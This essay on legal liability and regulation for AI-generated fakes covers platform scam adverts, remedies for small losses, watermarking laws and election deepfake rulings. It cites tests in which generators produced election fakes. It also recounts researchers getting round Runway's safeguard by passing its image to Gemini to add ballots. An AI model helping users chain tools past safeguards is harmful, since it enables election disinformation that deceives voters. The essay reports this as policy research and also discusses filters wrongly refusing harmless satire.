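Fraud victims usually do have standing to sue. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, had taken about $35 million from some 6,000 savers, mostly in Britain, the rest of Europe and Canada. It lured many of them with fake videos and news stories on Facebook and Google, in which celebrities such as the consumer adviser Martin Lewis appeared to recommend an investment. The average loss of about $5,800 is enough to sue over, but few savers can pursue a call centre in another country.

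The economist Joseph Stiglitz and his co-author Anya Schiffrin argue in The Point that the advertising platform is the cheapest cost avoider. A platform receives complaints, sees patterns across millions of adverts and controls what it shows, while a saver sees one convincing advert. They cite Reuters' finding that Meta served more than 15 billion "high risk" adverts a day, which brought in over $7 billion a year, and charged suspected scammers more than other advertisers. (Meta has said that the documents behind the reporting give a selective picture.)

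The higher price resembles the one in Hay and Spier's model, where the users who gain most from doing harm are the last to leave. Reuters' figures imply that Meta earned about an eighth of a cent each time it showed one of these adverts. If one showing in 100,000 caused a $500 loss, the harm would be half a cent per showing, four times what Meta earned. A platform that had to repay such losses would drop the adverts.

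Schiffrin and Stiglitz say that even large spending on prevention would probably reduce platforms' profits only marginally, but they don't estimate the reduction. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Meta had put the cost of verifying every advertiser at about $2 billion, plus a few percent of its revenue lost from advertisers who would leave. That is a lot even compared with fraud losses in the billions, only some of which verification would prevent. The cost of checking only the advertisers that Meta's own systems already flag would be much lower, and is the better candidate for Hand's B.

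Banks can also delay a suspicious transfer or freeze the account that receives it. The image generator's provider can do less, since the fraud also needs an advert, a website and a bank account.

### A loss of $2 each

Suppose a scammer uses a generated picture of a well-known doctor to sell a useless vitamin trial for $2. Half a million people buy it, losing $1 million in total, and the scammer vanishes. The platform that carried the advert could have checked the advertiser for $20,000, including the cost of annoying honest advertisers.

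The check is worth fifty times its price, but no buyer will spend $50 on a filing fee to recover $2. Judge Richard Posner wrote in a 2004 case that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $25". If nobody sues, the platform saves $20,000 by not checking. The table shows what the platform can expect to pay under different remedies, if the law makes it liable at all.

| Remedy | Assumption | Platform's expected payment | Does it run the check? |
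|---|---|---|---|
| Individual suits | Nobody sues | $0 | No |
| Class action | A lawyer takes the case and has an even chance | $500,000 | Yes |
| Suit by the doctor | 10% chance of a $50,000 award | $5,000 | No |
| Fine of $200,000 | 5% chance | $10,000 | No |
| Fine of $1 million | 5% chance | $50,000 | Yes |
| Duty to repay buyers | 10% of them claim | $100,000 | Yes |

A class action combines all the losses in one suit, but the total may still be too small to attract a lawyer. Suppose a case costs a lawyer $300,000 to bring and the fee is a third of the award. With an even chance of winning $1 million, the expected fee is about $167,000, so the lawyer would turn the case down. The combined loss would have to exceed $1.8 million to make the case worth bringing. A statute that gave each of 500,000 buyers a fixed $100 would attract lawyers, but the platform would then face a $50 million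 award for $1 million of harm, and might refuse many honest adverts to avoid it. Courts also often reject class actions for fraud, because each buyer must show that they relied on the false claim.

**Suits by the person shown.** The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest is suing Meta in California over cryptocurrency scams that used his face. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because it was not yet clear whether Meta's advertising tools had helped to make the adverts. Most people whose faces appear in scams cannot afford such a suit. Any award would also depend on the value of the face rather than the buyers' losses. Scammers can avoid this kind of suit by generating a person who doesn't exist, such as a fake doctor.

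**State enforcement and fines.** A state can sue on behalf of all the buyers, even though each lost only $2. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam adverts in December 2025. But officials have time for only a few cases, so a fine must be much larger than the cost of the check to deter companies from skipping it. With a 5% chance of enforcement, it must exceed $400,000. Internal documents seen by Reuters suggest that this matters in practice, since Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion and was earning $7 billion a year from the adverts.

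A duty to repay buyers gives the platform a reason to prevent scams even if few buyers would claim. In the example, the platform runs the check as long as more than 2% of buyers would ask for their money back. Handling a claim may cost more than the $2 repaid, but a platform that prevents the scam has no claims to handle.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 a claim. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed to make a platform reimburse banks if it leaves a fraudulent advert up after a warning. Australia, Singapore and Canada are considering duties on platforms, according to The Point.

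Scam victims, unlike the colleague in the photograph, can take precautions, so full repayment might make them less careful. British banks may therefore deduct up to £100 from a claim. That deduction is sensible for a $5,800 loss, but it would leave the vitamin buyers with nothing and give the firm no reason to protect them.

### Shavell's four grounds

Lawmakers can also set rules for firms before harm occurs. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares such regulation with liability on four grounds.

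Liability has an advantage over regulation when private parties know more than the authorities about how dangerous an activity is and how to make it safer, because it leaves the choice of precautions to those parties. This is true of a hosted image generator's safeguards, whose error rates the provider often keeps private. But neither the provider nor a regulator knows how much harm political fakes cause, so a court can't weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent.

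Liability does little to deter those who can't be made to pay damages, including scammers, most users and many small image apps. Google, Meta and OpenAI can pay, so this concern gives little reason to prefer regulation over liability for the largest companies.

A party that does not expect to be sued has no reason to take care, however rich it is. Makers of sexual deepfakes are likely to escape suit because victims struggle to identify them. Those responsible for the Maduro pictures and the $2 vitamin scam are almost certain to escape it, even when everybody knows who they are. This is the strongest reason to regulate political fakes and small frauds.

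Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless firms alike. This advantage disappears when the claims are tiny. If half a million people lost $2 each and each suit cost $50, they would spend $25 million to recover $1 million. Regulation is also cheap to supervise when a computer can follow the rule automatically, such as a rule that every generated picture must carry a mark.

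Shavell concludes that lawmakers already broadly follow these considerations, leaving typical torts mainly to liability and regulating serious dangers to health and the environment. A political fake resembles pollution more than an ordinary tort. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that combining the two is generally better than relying on either alone. In the vitamin example, requiring platforms to verify advertisers would stop most scams, and requiring them to repay victims would give them a reason to look for the scams that pass verification.

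### Would safeguards against sexual deepfakes curb political ones?

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues expect manufacturer liability for sexual deepfakes to curb political ones indirectly. To avoid that liability, companies would make the images their software generates traceable, and viewers could then recognize fake political images more easily.

Their other main safeguard, allowing sexual pictures to be made only from written prompts, would not stop a fake photograph of a candidate at an expensive dinner. Tracing would help more, but they want to require it only for pictures of real people. That would exclude the picture of the bridge in Lancaster and any picture of invented people stuffing ballot boxes.

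In OpenAI's tests, its checks blocked most attempts at sexual pictures but few attempts at political ones. Researchers at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, gave generators prompts about the 2026 election, and every tool produced convincing fakes, including a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and a picture of a raid on a voter registration drive (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the tests on six generators in October and found real improvement at only one company.

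That company was OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had begun to answer prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Yet the same month NewsGuard found that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). Both findings can be true because the prompts were different. In one month before the 2024 election, OpenAI had rejected over 250,000 requests to depict candidates (Greene et al., 2025). Its looser 2025 policy on public figures probably explains part of the change.

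A company's decisions about political pictures therefore seem to matter more than its safeguards against sexual ones. Companies can also move in opposite directions. Ahmed reports that while ChatGPT was becoming stricter about election fraud, Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

Users can also easily get around one company's safeguards with another company's tool. When Ahmed's team asked the video company Runway's generator for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew ordinary letters instead. The team then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked for ballots, and Gemini added them, so making only Runway liable would have achieved little.

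### Watermarks and labels

The EU and California both regulate the marking of AI-generated content. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, sound, video and text in a form that software can read. The duty applies to systems that reach the market on or after August 2, 2026, and older systems had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The article also requires those who use AI professionally, such as campaigns, to disclose that a realistic fake is artificial.

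California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2026. It requires large providers to put information about a picture's origin into the file and to offer the public a free detection tool. Government lawyers enforce it, with penalties of $5,000 per violation, so nobody has to show a personal loss. From January 2027, large online platforms must also show users any origin information in a file.

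The mark in Google's pictures helped journalists expose some of the Maduro fakes within days. But a mark helps viewers only if the generator adds it, it survives copying and reposting, and somebody checks for it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of fakes start with a mark, half of those keep it, and platforms check for it 30% of the time. Only 13.5% of fakes would carry a warning. Doubling the rate of checking would raise that to 27%, while marking every fake would raise it only to 15%.

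Checking is the weak step in practice too. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, tested chatbots after the Californian law took effect and found that they still failed to identify generated pictures, and that most don't look for the labels the law requires. Gemini's pictures carried a visible watermark in the spring but not in October, though the invisible one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

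A skilled user can remove a watermark, and someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that an image is real. A watermark can also mislead, because a photographer may have used AI only to brighten a real picture.

### Election deepfake laws and the First Amendment

Some American states have tried to punish deceptive political images directly. A 2024 California law let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue the person who distributed it, even without a particular injury of their own. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged the law. In August 2025 a federal judge struck it down under the First Amendment. The judge had earlier objected that the label the law required on satire would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. The same month he struck down a companion law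 that required large platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with Section 230.

Minnesota's law against election deepfakes survived a first challenge in January 2025, but the ruling did not settle whether such a law is constitutional. The judge found that Kohls lacked standing because he labelled his videos as parody, and that a state legislator who had joined him had waited too long.

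These difficulties apply much less to scam adverts, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud. A legislature can require platforms to verify their advertisers without judging anyone's political views.

### Duties on toolmakers or laws against misuse

In *The Deepfake Challenge*, Ball argues that states should punish people who spread particular kinds of malicious content, rather than impose duties on developers and platforms in advance. He says it is unclear whether they can stop deceptive content at all, and that rules requiring them to do so create an illusion of safety while burdening every firm. He thinks laws against specific misuse are easier to enforce because they respond to a demonstrated harm.

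The cost of a general duty could be large. Suppose the law required a filter for misleading political pictures, and it wrongly refused one in a thousand of the 4 billion images a week made with OpenAI's tools. It would block 4 million harmless images a week. If each one blocked meant a loss of 10 cents, the cost would be about $21 million a year at one company, and nobody has measured the benefit. The filter would probably make this mistake most often with satire, because satire looks so much like deception.

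But Ball's preferred laws have weaknesses too. California's law on distributing election deepfakes targeted specific misuse, and the court struck it down. Punishing misuse after the fact also depends on somebody finding the culprit and having a reason to act, which was what was missing in Lancaster.

A duty to mark pictures avoids most of what worries Ball, because tools would not have to refuse any requests. If the Lancaster picture came from a tool that adds marks, and the file still carried one, Network Rail could have learned in minutes that the picture was fake, which took its inspectors an hour and a half.
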